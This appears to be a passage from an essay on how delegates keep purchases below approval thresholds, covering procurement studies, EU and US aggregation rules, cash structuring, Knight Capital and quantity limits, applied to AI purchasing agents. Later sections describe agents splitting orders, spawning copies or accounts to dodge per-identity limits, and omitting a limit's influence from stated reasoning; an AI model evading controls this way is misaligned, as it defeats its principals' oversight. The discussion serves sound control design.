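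Still, officials' choice between the two methods has a plausible economic explanation. In the paper's model, a buyer who shifts makes one purchase at the threshold value *k*, while a buyer who splits makes several and pays the cost of an auction, *t*, each time. With *n* competing bidders whose costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the purchase, the expected price is 2/(*n* + 1) of that value. Each piece therefore leaves the buyer with a benefit of *k*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), and splitting is better than shifting when this exceeds *t*, or

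*k* > *t*(*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1).

With four bidders and an auction that takes effort the buyer values at $6,000, the buyer prefers splitting to shifting when the threshold is above $10,000. At a threshold of $7,112, an extra piece would bring a benefit of $4,267, so the buyer prefers to shift. At $71,120, it would bring $42,672, far more than the value of the effort another auction takes. Raising a limit can therefore encourage splitting, because each piece that fits below it brings a larger benefit. A simpler explanation for why officials mostly shift is that Colombian law prohibits only splitting.

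At the lower threshold, officials also bunched almost twice as much in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, probably because they wanted to spend their budgets before the year ended. The inequality for when splitting is worthwhile includes the loss from waiting for a decision, and a deadline increases that loss.

### Two ways to recognise a split purchase

The Colombian rule doesn't take the supplier into account, so it would flag the five orders of 12 warehouse sensors if the purchasing agent placed them with five different suppliers in the same week. But it would miss them if the agent placed one order a month or varied the order sizes enough, which is why Ivars and Olave Cruz call the method naive.

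Civio's rule for Spain had the opposite weakness. It grouped all the small contracts that one public body had given one company within a year, and flagged the group if the total exceeded the limit. This catches an order spread over many months but not one spread over several suppliers. In the first seven months of 2019, the rule flagged more than 6,500 contracts, over 5% of the small contracts on the government's platform. The flagged contracts were worth more than €53 million in total.

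Neither rule proves that a buyer split a purchase. Spain's procurement regulator lets a company win several small contracts from the same body if each makes sense on its own. Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) therefore treats a flagged group as a reason to examine the files, which must include a justification for keeping the contracts separate. Some groups need little examination. For example, the agency that runs Spanish prison canteens bought €14,999 of flour from a company and ordered the same amount again three days later.

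### Whether avoiding a threshold does harm

Researchers broadly agree that officials keep contracts below approval thresholds, but disagree about whether this harms the public. Comparing contracts on either side of a threshold cannot settle the question, because officials choose which contracts to move below it. A badly run project just below the limit might have gone badly under any procedure.

A Czech reform let public bodies preselect the companies that could compete for contracts below certain values. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) shows that contracts then bunched just below those values in construction and services and, to a lesser extent, in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner could hide its owners tripled. In a separate study of more than 15,300 Czech tenders from 2005 to 2010, Palguta found that manipulation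 grew much more among contracts won by companies with anonymous owners than among those won by companies whose owners the public could trace. Hidden ownership does not prove corruption, but it helps an official who wants to award a contract to a friend or to himself.

The Czech Republic changed its thresholds again in 2012 and 2016. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found that construction contracts clustered again below the new thresholds, and that final prices fell when the rules left officials less discretion. In Hungary, a reform allowed buyers to avoid open auctions below a certain contract value. Szucs (*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, 2024) found that buyers manipulated contract values to qualify, and that the extra discretion raised prices and led them to choose less productive contractors. The winning contractors also had more political connections (Stockholm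 University, *Ferenc Szucs in Journal of the European Economic Association*, 2023).

Splitting contracts can go together with favouritism. Economists who studied a reform that lowered a threshold for discretionary awards found that buyers responded mainly by splitting. The split contracts were more likely to go to sellers associated with favouritism and performed slightly worse after the award. The economists found no sign that buyers used their discretion to get better quality. They also found that less transparent buyers manipulated more.

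Carril reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the United States. Contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 needed the full procedure before the 2011 change and could use the simplified one afterwards. With fewer rules, their average cost overruns fell by $2,800, or 32%, and their average delays by 5.7 days, or 7%. Officials also modified and terminated them less often. A different mix of contracts could explain some of this, but the results barely changed when Carril compared purchases of the same product by the same office. However, the measures do not show whether the initial price was too high, and a generous price may help a project finish within its budget.

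Results were similar in Italy, under a stricter system. Between 2000 and 2005, Italian public bodies could more easily restrict an auction for building works to invited companies if the project's value was below €200,000 or €300,000. An engineer employed by the buyer estimated that value from a list of standard costs. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022), which used data from about 10,000 administrations, found bunching just below the thresholds in those run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not in municipalities and provinces, which have elected leaders. Manipulated projects attracted fewer bidders but had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. The same suppliers won repeatedly and tended to be financially safer. When a 2006 reform moved the thresholds, manipulation fell and results got worse.

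In these data, repeat awards to a trusted builder look the same as repeat awards to one who pays bribes. Coviello and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows for both, since an official who takes bribes may still choose a better and more expensive contractor. Their results are an average over officials who take bribes and officials who don't.

In Colombia, the researchers found no consistent effect at the lower threshold on the number of bidders, the share of repeat winners or the length of contracts. They also found no difference between estimated and final prices, and conclude that shifting saves money. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that many contracts later outgrow the upper threshold, which is consistent with these results at the lower one.

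Coviello and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because strict rules restrain corruption where institutions are weak but mostly hinder honest officials where institutions are strong. The Czech, Hungarian and American results fit this account. Italy fits less well because its perceived corruption is high for a rich country, though Coviello and colleagues point out that it also has unusually extensive monitoring. The studies cover few countries, and the rules and purchases differ in each, so the effect of institutions is hard to isolate.

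Another explanation for why contracts perform worse under strict rules is that most officials are honest and use their discretion well. Using a model, Carril estimates that officials who share the government's goals handle more than 82% of transactions. But Carril inferred that percentage from the worse performance itself, without observing the officials' motives, so it is not independent evidence for this explanation.

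The type of manipulation may matter too. Ivars and Olave Cruz calculate that shifting always leaves the public better off than letting buyers choose their auction freely, while splitting does so only when the threshold is low. This fits the link between splitting and favouritism, and the good results in the United States, where officials seem mainly to have shifted. However, their Colombian model leaves out corruption, and buyers in Colombia could not handpick a supplier on either side of the threshold.

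Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. The Czech and Hungarian studies looked mostly at prices and at who won, while Carril and the Italian team looked at what happened after the award. Carril and colleagues found that when US defence officials advertised contracts around the $25,000 threshold, the number of bids rose by about 60% and prices fell by 6%, but overruns became 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. The lower prices outweighed the cost of overruns for simple goods but not for complex purchases, because officials could no longer keep out companies likely to perform badly. Carril and colleagues estimate that requirements suited to the complexity of each purchase would save $104 million a year, or 2% of spending.

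Avoidance is therefore most likely to cause harm when competition would have been useful and the official has someone to favour. It can help when the official knows the suppliers and the rule is too strict for the purchase. A principal who discovers bunching should find out what the delegates were trying to avoid before tightening the limit.

Sometimes the threshold should be raised. Carril's model puts the best US threshold at $345,000. The actual threshold rose from $250,000 to $350,000 in 2025, according to the Department of Energy (2025). Since the model uses prices from before 2011, the new threshold is still lower than the model's in real terms. Portugal cut its limit for awarding goods and services contracts directly from €75,000 to €20,000 under rules that took effect in 2018, according to Trindade's *Bunching Below Thresholds* (2021). In September 2026 it substantially raised its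 limits for direct awards, according to CMS's *Amendment to the Public Contracts Code*. Czech and American experience suggests that officials will soon start clustering contracts just below the new limits.

### From officials to AI agents

An AI agent can have as much reason as an official to stay below a threshold. But the officials in these studies also had careers, habits and legal liability, which affected how and how often they avoided the rules.

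The proportions of shifting and splitting in Colombia are therefore a poor guide to what software agents will do. A Colombian official who splits a purchase breaks the law and has to run another two-week auction for each piece. An agent that only places orders faces neither obstacle, so it may split far more. Elected Italian administrations did not bunch at all, and Coviello and colleagues suspect that they feared a scandal before the next election. An agent does not run for election, although the people who deploy it may want to protect their reputations. American officials took about a year to adjust fully to a new threshold, while an agent can read the new limit before its next order.

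The explanations for harm also need care when applied to AI agents. An agent has no relatives in business to favor, but the employee who writes its instructions might have some, and a supplier could try to influence the agent. The benefits that Carril and the Italian researchers found seem to depend on officials' knowledge of their suppliers, which an agent choosing from a catalogue may not have.

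A principal can still use the researchers' methods and improve on them in one respect. Colombian ministries differ from environmental agencies, but a company can run identical copies of an agent and randomly assign them different limits. If half the copies have a $10,000 limit and half have a $15,000 limit, and each group's orders cluster just below its own limit, the limit is causing the clustering. The company would need to give both groups similar work and enough orders for a pattern to emerge.

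A lack of bunching is less informative. Officials who split a purchase usually keep the pieces large because every extra contract takes effort. An agent without that reason could order the 60 sensors one at a time for $800 each, far below a $10,000 threshold. A chart of order values would then show many small orders and no spike just below the threshold.

Restructuring can be invisible on the chart. The sensor lease would appear as a small payment and the free trial as zero. Most of the procurement studies rely on the recorded value of each contract, which may not include renewals, guarantees or promises of exclusivity. The Colombian data do include duration, and the contracts that bunched below the threshold were mostly short, so there is no clear sign that buyers there accepted longer commitments in return for lower prices. A principal looking for restructuring in an agent's purchases would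 have to compare the length and cancellation terms of contracts just below the limit with those of other contracts, and check whether those terms changed when the limit did.

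## Adding up related commitments

A principal can catch most split orders with a monetary threshold if it applies the threshold to the whole commitment instead of each transaction. It then has to decide how to value a commitment and which transactions belong to it. Lawmakers have answered both questions for public purchasing, and financial regulators have answered the second for banks, which must report large cash transactions.

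### What a commitment is worth

Public bodies in the European Union value their purchases under Article 5 of Directive 2014/24, *Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement*, and compare the result with the thresholds above which the directive's tendering rules apply. The buyer starts from the total it expects to pay, excluding value-added tax but including any options and renewals that the procurement documents explicitly set out. If a one-year contract lets the buyer extend it for four more years, the buyer must value it as a five-year contract from the start, even if it doubts that it will extend.

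Contracts with monthly payments need further rules because they may not state a total. For a fixed-term lease of products, the buyer counts the payments for the whole term. If the term is longer than 12 months, the buyer also adds the residual value, which is the estimated worth of the goods at the end of the lease. For a lease with no end date, the buyer counts 48 monthly payments. Similar rules apply to service contracts that do not state a total price, except that the buyer counts at most 48 months, even if the fixed term is longer.

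The company that leases 60 warehouse sensors for $800 a month could use the same methods for its own $10,000 gate:

| Arrangement at $800 a month | What the company counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 60-month lease | Full term, plus residual value | $48,000 or more |
| One-year lease with options for four more years | Term and options | $48,000 or more |
| Lease with no end date | 48 months | $38,400 |
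| 60-month monitoring service with no total price | 48 months | $38,400 |
| One-year lease with no right to renew | 12 months | $9,600 |

The first four would go to a manager. The last would pass, but the company can withdraw after a year, so its commitment really is smaller.

Counting 48 months for an open-ended lease is a convention. A company that can cancel with a month's notice is bound to pay only $800, though it will pay $96,000 if it keeps the sensors for ten years. Counting only the notice period would measure the company's legal obligation more accurately, but would understate the cost of subscriptions that nobody gets round to cancelling. For an AI agent that signs up for services on behalf of busy people, the 48-month count is probably the better default, even though any open-ended subscription at $209 a month or more would need a manager's approval.

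A delegate may also be able to choose whichever row of the table gives the lower value. At $200 a month, a 60-month lease counts as at least $12,000, while a 60-month service with no total price counts as $9,600 and stays under the limit. Article 5 forbids buyers from choosing a valuation method in order to escape the directive, but someone then has to prove that intention. A company can avoid the problem by using the same formula for leases and services.

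Under the U.S. Code's *Simplified procedures for small purchases*, the General Services Administration compares the average annual rent of a multiyear building lease with the threshold. A ten-year office lease at $340,000 a year therefore falls below a $350,000 threshold, although the total rent is $3.4 million. The rule covers only real property. If a company valued equipment the same way, the 60-month sensor lease would count as $9,600 and fall below the approval threshold.

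Sometimes nobody knows the price when the buyer places the order, as when a repairer has to take a machine apart to find the fault. Part 12 of *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten US rules for buying commercial products and services, lets federal officials place an unpriced order in such cases if they include a realistic monetary limit. If the work would cost more, the supplier must hold off and send a quotation. A gate can compare that limit with its threshold. It could treat the free sensor trial in the same way. If the terms include a renewal price of $800 a month, the company would count the renewal, and if they leave the price open, the agent would have to obtain a maximum before accepting.

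Rules differ on whether orders placed under a standing account with a supplier must be added together. In the EU, a buyer that sets up a framework agreement for placing orders as needs arise must count the maximum value of all the contracts it expects over the agreement's full term. The American equivalent, which the rules describe as a kind of "charge account", must state a limit for each purchase but need not have an overall limit. An agent with such an account and a $10,000 limit per order could still buy up to $50,000 of sensors in five orders.

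### Which transactions belong together

The principal also needs a rule for grouping related orders. Valuing each contract correctly does not help with those five orders, because each one is in fact worth $9,600.

For purchases that are regular or that the buyer intends to renew, Article 5 groups successive contracts of the same type over 12 months. The buyer can base the total on what it spent in the previous 12 months or financial year, adjusted for expected changes, or on what it expects to spend in the 12 months after the first delivery. With an AI agent, using past spending is safer because the payment records already exist, whereas the agent might write the forecast itself. But past spending is zero for a new need, such as the company's first order of sensors. A gate can calculate both figures and use the higher one.

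When an EU buyer divides a project, or a purchase of similar goods, into separate lots, it adds up the value of all the lots. If the total reaches the threshold, every lot normally has to follow the directive's procedures, however small it is. The buyer may use a simpler process for lots worth less than €80,000 for goods and services, or €1 million for building works, but these lots can make up no more than 20% of the total value, so the buyer can't exempt the whole project by splitting it. A 20% allowance on the $48,000 of sensors would be $9,600, so the company's agent could place only one order of 12 without approval.

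Another rule would catch a project split between equipment and installation. When valuing a works contract, the buyer must include any goods and services that it provides to the contractor and that the contractor needs for the job. If the installation counted as works, the Washington State port with $55,000 of equipment and $12,000 of installation would have to value the installation contract at $67,000, even if it bought the equipment separately and gave it to the installer.

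Article 5 also contains a general ban on subdividing a purchase with the effect of keeping it outside the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. The buyer's motive does not matter, but an auditor still has to decide which purchases were originally a single purchase and whether the reasons are good enough.

### The American ban on dividing requirements

In US law, the micro-purchase threshold is the limit for buying without competitive quotes, and the simplified acquisition threshold is the limit for using a simpler procedure. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule from the agencies that write the government's purchasing regulation, adjusted both for inflation on October 1, 2025. It raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000. Based on averages for fiscal years 2022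 to 2024, the first change brings about 49,000 more awards below the micro-purchase threshold, an increase of 9%, and the second extends the simpler procedure to about 5,150 more, an increase of 2%.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bars officials from dividing a purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold into smaller ones in order to use the simplified procedures. That provision does not mention the lower micro-purchase threshold, but the purchasing regulation used to cover both. Schwabe's *Part 13—Simplified Acquisition Procedures*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that under the old Part 13 officials could not "break down requirements" merely to get below either threshold.

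The government began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025. The new Part 13 in *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban but mentions only the simplified acquisition threshold, and the part now covers only products and services that are not commercially available. Ordinary goods such as sensors come under Part 12, which forbids officials from dividing requirements whose total exceeds "a threshold identified in this subpart". That sentence appears before Part 12's first subpart, so it is unclear which thresholds it covers. The subpart on micro-purchases has no ban of its own.

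Suppose a federal office orders its 60 sensors in four batches of 15, at $12,000 a batch, to avoid asking for quotes. The ban in the statute does not apply, because the $48,000 total is far below $350,000. The old regulation plainly prohibited the split, but whether the new one does depends on what "this subpart" means. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for defence buyers, takes the strict reading and lists a ban on splitting purchases to avoid a higher threshold among the restrictions on micro-purchases.

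Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the rewritten text, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, a September 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The council published formal proposed rules for both parts that month and took comments until October 19. A company that writes its own ban can avoid the same doubt by naming every threshold it protects.

### Purpose and effect in cash reporting

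The American bans depend on an official's purpose in dividing a purchase ("merely to permit use" of an easier procedure), while the EU ban depends on the division's effect. US law on cash reporting combines both tests, and its history shows how hard it is to apply a test of purpose.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person, and if the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as the same bank. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day, so a customer cannot stay below the threshold by paying in $6,000 on Saturday and another $6,000 on Monday.

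A customer can still pay in $9,500 a day from Monday to Friday, $47,500 in all, without any day's total reaching the threshold. Using a different bank each time also works, since no bank has a record of the deposits at the others. Congress addressed these gaps in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which makes it a crime to structure transactions with one or more financial institutions for the purpose of evading the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person is also breaking another law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

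Waldemar Ratzlaf, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. A casino employee then went with him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. The aggregation rule could not have stopped him, because each bank sold him only one check.

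Ratzlaf admitted he had wanted to avoid the banks' reports. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough to convict him, and the jury did. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. The criminal penalty at the time applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", so the majority held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

The majority rejected the government's argument that ordinary people do not structure cash innocently. It gave the example of a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others, it said, might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The majority also cited an old example involving the Stamp Act of 1862, which put a two-cent duty on checks of $20 or more. A careful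 person who owed $20 could write two $10 checks and pay no duty.

After the decision, the government had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally had no evidence of whether the defendants knew the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. People already convicted petitioned the courts. Congress removed the word "willfully" for structuring offences effective September 23, 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

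The business owner who fears an audit would therefore be guilty today, even though all her money is legitimate. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because that is how much the till holds would not be guilty. Their deposits look the same in the bank's records because the two differ only in their reasons for making them.

### Which test can apply to software

An investigator could read an AI agent's instructions and any reasoning it wrote down, but these are unlikely to establish its purpose. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested under pressure mostly gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule. An agent that places five orders could likewise write that the warehouse needs sensors by Friday. That might be the whole explanation, or the agent might have left out the influence of the $10,000 limit. Giving identical copies of an agent different limits can show that the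 limit influences their orders in general, but not why a particular order was for 12 sensors.

The cash-reporting offence also works by deterrence. The threat of prison may stop a person from visiting a second bank, but it does not deter a program. The principal can switch the agent off or retrain it, but only after it has bought the sensors.

A test of effect needs only the amounts, the dates and some way to link the orders, and a gate can apply it before the money leaves. It will also catch innocent cases, such as the Army cardholder who received an unexpected second request two days after the first and would have to get approval for it. Convicting someone in an innocent case would be a serious injustice, which is essentially what worried the majority in Ratzlaf's case. At an approval gate, a false alarm leads only to a review, which costs perhaps $50 of a manager's time. The principal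 can therefore add up everything the agent buys within a set period without determining the agent's motive.

Purpose still matters when judging the people who work with the agent. An employee who tells an agent to keep every order below $10,000 has put the intention in writing, and the company can discipline the employee for it. A person also needs to decide whether the exception for "objective reasons" in Article 5 applies. An agent can suggest that two purchases are unrelated, but if it can also accept its own suggestion, it can use the exception to avoid the approval requirement.

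### Why dividing a purchase cannot lower a total

Suppose a delegate divides a commitment worth *V* into pieces priced *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ. A gate on single transactions triggers only if the most expensive piece reaches the threshold *T*:

max(*p*₁, … *p*ₙ) ≥ *T*

The delegate can make the largest piece as small as the goods allow by adding more pieces. A cumulative limit triggers when the sum reaches the threshold:

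*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≥ *T*

However the delegate divides the purchase, the prices add up to at least *V*, or more if the smaller orders lose a volume discount. The number of orders and the cost of placing each one no longer matter.

With a cumulative limit of $10,000, the first order of 12 sensors passes at $9,600. The second would bring the total to $19,200, so it goes to a manager. The limit therefore keeps the amount that passes without review below $10,000.

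A principal can undo this protection by resetting the total to zero after each approval. The agent's third order would then pass like the first, the fourth would go to the manager and the fifth would pass, so three of the five orders would avoid review. Keeping the running total and having the manager approve a new ceiling is safer. A manager who agrees to the whole project can raise the ceiling to $48,000 and does not need to see the remaining orders.

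The sum must include every related commitment. If an agent places one order through the purchasing system and pays for another with an employee's card, the two may be totaled separately and each total may stay below the limit. The same happens if an advertiser divides a campaign between two plans under AdCP, because its software subtracts each purchase from only one plan's budget. Several agents that submit requests at the same moment can cause a similar error. Ratzlaf's method was the simplest version, since each bank had an accurate total of its own transactions but none had the combined total.

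The company must also decide which purchases to add together. If it counts everything one agent buys, the agent can't keep an order out of the total by describing it differently. But if the agent also buys $40,000 of routine supplies a month, a monthly limit of $10,000 would send most of its work to a manager. Raising the limit to $50,000 would end the needless reviews, but the whole $48,000 sensor purchase could then go through without review in a month when the agent bought few supplies.

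The company could instead keep the $10,000 limit and add up commitments separately for each supplier, product type or project. This causes fewer reviews but gives the delegate more ways to avoid them. Totals by supplier miss an order spread across five suppliers, and totals by product type would have missed the Zaragoza air base's ovens and cupboards. Totals by project would catch both, as long as someone other than the delegate assigns the project codes.

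Finally, the principal adds together only the pieces that fall within a set period, known as the window. A delegate willing to wait can commit almost the full limit in every window. A $10,000 limit allows nearly $3.65 million a year if the window is one day, nearly $120,000 if it is a month, and just under $10,000 if it is a year. If the window is a calendar month, an agent can also place a $9,600 order on January 31 and another on February 1 without exceeding the limit in either month. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 30 days, adds the two together.

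### Hard cases

Suppose the company wants to try 12 sensors in one corner of the warehouse and buy the other 48 only if they work. Article 5 counts all 60 from the start if the pilot contract includes an option on the other 48, or if the company already proposes to buy the full set in separate lots. If the company has not decided whether to buy the rest, its estimate covers only the pilot, though an outsider may find it hard to tell this case from a planned split.

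A cumulative limit applies whether or not the buyer planned the later purchases. The pilot passes at $9,600, and the next order goes to the manager. By then the warehouse already has 12 sensors from one supplier, so the manager has to choose between buying more of them and wasting the first batch. Asking the delegate to state any likely follow-on purchase with the first order lets the manager object earlier. The delegate may leave this out, so the running total is still necessary.

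If two departments each order 10 sensors for $8,000, the company pays $16,000. Under the EU rule, a public body must add up the purchases of all its operational units, except that those of a unit independently responsible for its own procurement can be valued separately. The exception means independent units don't have to track each other's spending, but it also gives an organisation a reason to create more of them, much as a bank could spread its risk over subsidiaries in Galichon's argument.

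Whether a company should count two departments' orders separately or together depends on what the manager is there to check. If the main worry is that a department will buy something useless, each department's own total may be enough. If the manager wants to negotiate a discount or know how many devices are joining the company's network, the orders should be counted together. When the same AI purchasing system serves both departments, it already holds both sets of records, so adding them up takes little work and the case for an exception is weaker than it is for separate offices with separate staff.

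Purchases timed to fall just outside the window are less of a problem when the delegate needs to finish soon. With a rolling 12-month window, an agent would need more than four years to place five orders of 12 sensors without review. That delay matters even for software, because the agent cannot finish its task in the meantime.

Annual contracts are harder to deal with. If the company signs a one-year sensor lease for $9,600 and takes out another when it ends, a 12-month total may never reach the $10,000 threshold. The company can leave each year, but that means little if the agent renews the lease without a person considering whether to stop. One remedy is to count each renewal together with the contract it replaces, however old that contract is. The second year's lease would then bring the total to $19,200 and need a manager's approval. Small subscriptions would rarely need approval under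 this rule, because one at $100 a month would take more than eight years to reach the threshold.

Commitments that have no price don't raise the total, whichever window or grouping the company uses. Article 5 values insurance at the premium and banking services at the fees, commissions and interest, all amounts the buyer expects to pay. If an agent guarantees another firm's $48,000 debt without charge, the company pays nothing unless that firm defaults, so the guarantee adds $0 to the total when the agent signs it. A promise to buy sensors from only one supplier also adds $0, and the announcement to 100,000 customers adds only $16.

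## Quantity limits

A quantity limit compares a count *q*, such as units or months, with a threshold *Q*. Price is not part of the comparison, so a discount, deferred payment or free offer does not make the commitment look smaller. The limit can therefore catch commitments that appear cheap or free under a money gate, such as the sensor trial and the email to 100,000 customers.

### What a limit can count

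Suppose the company buying the sensors keeps its $10,000 gate and adds one quantity limit to it. Each kind of limit catches some of the purchases that the money gate let through and misses others:

| What the limit counts | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per order | 20 sensors | One order for 60 sensors after the price falls to $160 | Five orders of 12 |
| Number of orders | Three a month | Five orders in one month | A single 60-month lease |
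| Rate | 1,000 emails an hour | 100,000 emails sent at once | The same emails sent over 100 hours |
| Length of commitment | 12 months, including renewals | The 60-month lease and the free trial that renews automatically | Five orders of 12 |
| People or records affected | 10,000 people per mailing | The $16 announcement | Ten mailings to 10,000 people each |
| Position held | 20 sensors in use | Five orders of 12, however far apart | A free guarantee or a promise of exclusivity |

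A position is the amount the principal holds at a given moment, and limiting it catches the most cases in this example. The single order, the five orders, the lease and the free trial all end with 60 sensors on the company's network, so a limit of 20 sensors in use would stop all of them. The limit also needs no time window, because if the agent waits a year between orders, the company still has the first 12 sensors and they still count. But a ten-year lease on 15 sensors would pass, because the position measures how many sensors the company has, not how long it must pay for them.

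A rate limit mostly gives people time to notice a mistake and stop it. If an agent is sending 100,000 emails at a limit of 1,000 an hour, an employee who spots a wrong price within the first hour can stop at least 99,000 of them. If nobody is watching, all the emails go out in just over four days.

### Whose total it is

Quantity limits close part of the gap, but a delegate can get around a per-order limit by splitting the order, just as with a money limit. A cumulative limit prevents this, but the total has to be counted against some identity. If each identity has a limit of *Q* and the delegate can act through *m* identities, it can obtain up to *m* × *Q*. A quantity limit therefore resists splitting better when it is harder for the delegate to start a new count. A per-order limit is the weakest because every order starts a new count. A per-person limit is stronger because the delegate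 has to recruit people or forge their documents.

If a quantity limit applies to each agent or account separately, an AI agent may be able to get around it easily by starting a copy of itself or opening another account. The company should keep one total for all orders placed on its behalf, whichever copy or account places them.

### Knight Capital's missing count

Small orders can build up to a dangerous total even when nobody is trying to avoid a limit. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident.

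Knight used a program called a router to fill a customer's order, known as the parent, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. An old part of the router counted the shares traded and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent. Knight stopped using this code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether the old code still worked.

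In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on the old code, so when customers' orders arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran the old code and began sending child orders with no count to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but the router never received this information.

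In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per parent order. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably not have stopped them.

The unexpected shares piled up in a Knight account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Staff monitored positions on a screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second, and even an enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half.

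People could not react that quickly. Knight's staff tried to help by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse by switching on the old code there too.

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required stronger controls. A broker must block orders that would push a customer's total, or the broker's overall total, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also block erroneous orders that are too large or badly priced, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. In the first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

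Duplicates are hard to define for a router, because it is built to send many similar orders. The SEC said Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A company could check its purchasing agent the same way. If a manager has approved a need for 60 sensors, the gate can stop the sixty-first, however the agent divides the orders.

### Several limits for one trading agent

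A principal can also apply several quantity and money limits at once. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority as conditions change, and uses a trading agent as the test case. The agent has limits on order value, position, gross exposure, net exposure, daily loss and number of orders. Knight's figures show why a trading agent might need all of them:

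| Limit | What Knight's trades would have shown |
|---|---|
| Order value | About 100 shares per trade |
| Position in one stock | $43 million on average |
| Gross exposure | $6.65 billion |
| Net exposure | $350 million |
| Daily loss | More than $460 million in the end |
| Number of orders | Millions in 45 minutes |

The order-value limit would have missed the problem. A limit on the number of orders would have caught it, though a broker that sends so many orders on a normal day would need a high limit. A daily loss limit works whatever the cause of the loss, but it triggers only after the agent has lost money, when it may hold positions that are expensive to sell. Knight had an automatic shutdown of this kind for some of one trading group's strategies, but it did not cover the router.

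Gross and net exposure differ in how they treat positions that point in opposite directions. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ are the values of the positions, with purchases positive and short sales (sales of shares the trader does not own) negative, then

gross exposure = |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ|

net exposure = |*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ|

Netting assumes that the stocks a firm has bought and those it has sold short move together. If every stock had fallen by 5%, Knight would have lost $175 million on the shares it had bought and gained $157.5 million on those it had sold short, for a loss of $17.5 million, or 5% of its net exposure. But if the stocks it had bought had fallen by 5% while those it had sold short rose by 5%, it would have lost $332.5 million. A software fault had chosen Knight's 154 stocks, so they were not selected as a hedge, and its actual loss was larger than its entire net exposure.

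If only net positions are limited, a delegate can also increase its total positions without approval by matching each new purchase with a sale. A gross limit alone would discourage traders from reducing risk by holding positions that truly offset each other. Using both limits avoids these problems.

Suppose a purchasing agent agrees to buy 60 sensors for $48,000 and to resell them to another firm for the same price. Its net commitment is zero, but if the other firm backs out, the company still owes $48,000. The approval gate should count the purchase in full and treat the resale separately.

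Shajari also addresses limits that change between approval and action. In one example, new evidence leads the system to lower an agent's trading limit while an approved order is waiting in a queue. Each approval carries the version number of the authority in force when it was given, so the gate rejects the order because its approval is out of date and requires a new one. A severe market disruption could likewise lower the agent's position limits, make human approval compulsory or restrict the agent to giving recommendations. Shajari tested the rules with a simulated broker, so the results show that the software can enforce them but not how well they would limit losses in a real market.

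### A limit on grams per person

American pharmacies limit sales of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy medicines, because it is also the main ingredient in illegally made methamphetamine. A law passed in 2006 limits each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month, however many transactions they make. Sellers must check the customer's identity and record the sale. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how well these rules worked.

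The daily limit stops a customer from buying a month's supply at once, but on its own it would allow 108 grams over 30 days. The monthly limit reduces that total by more than 90%.

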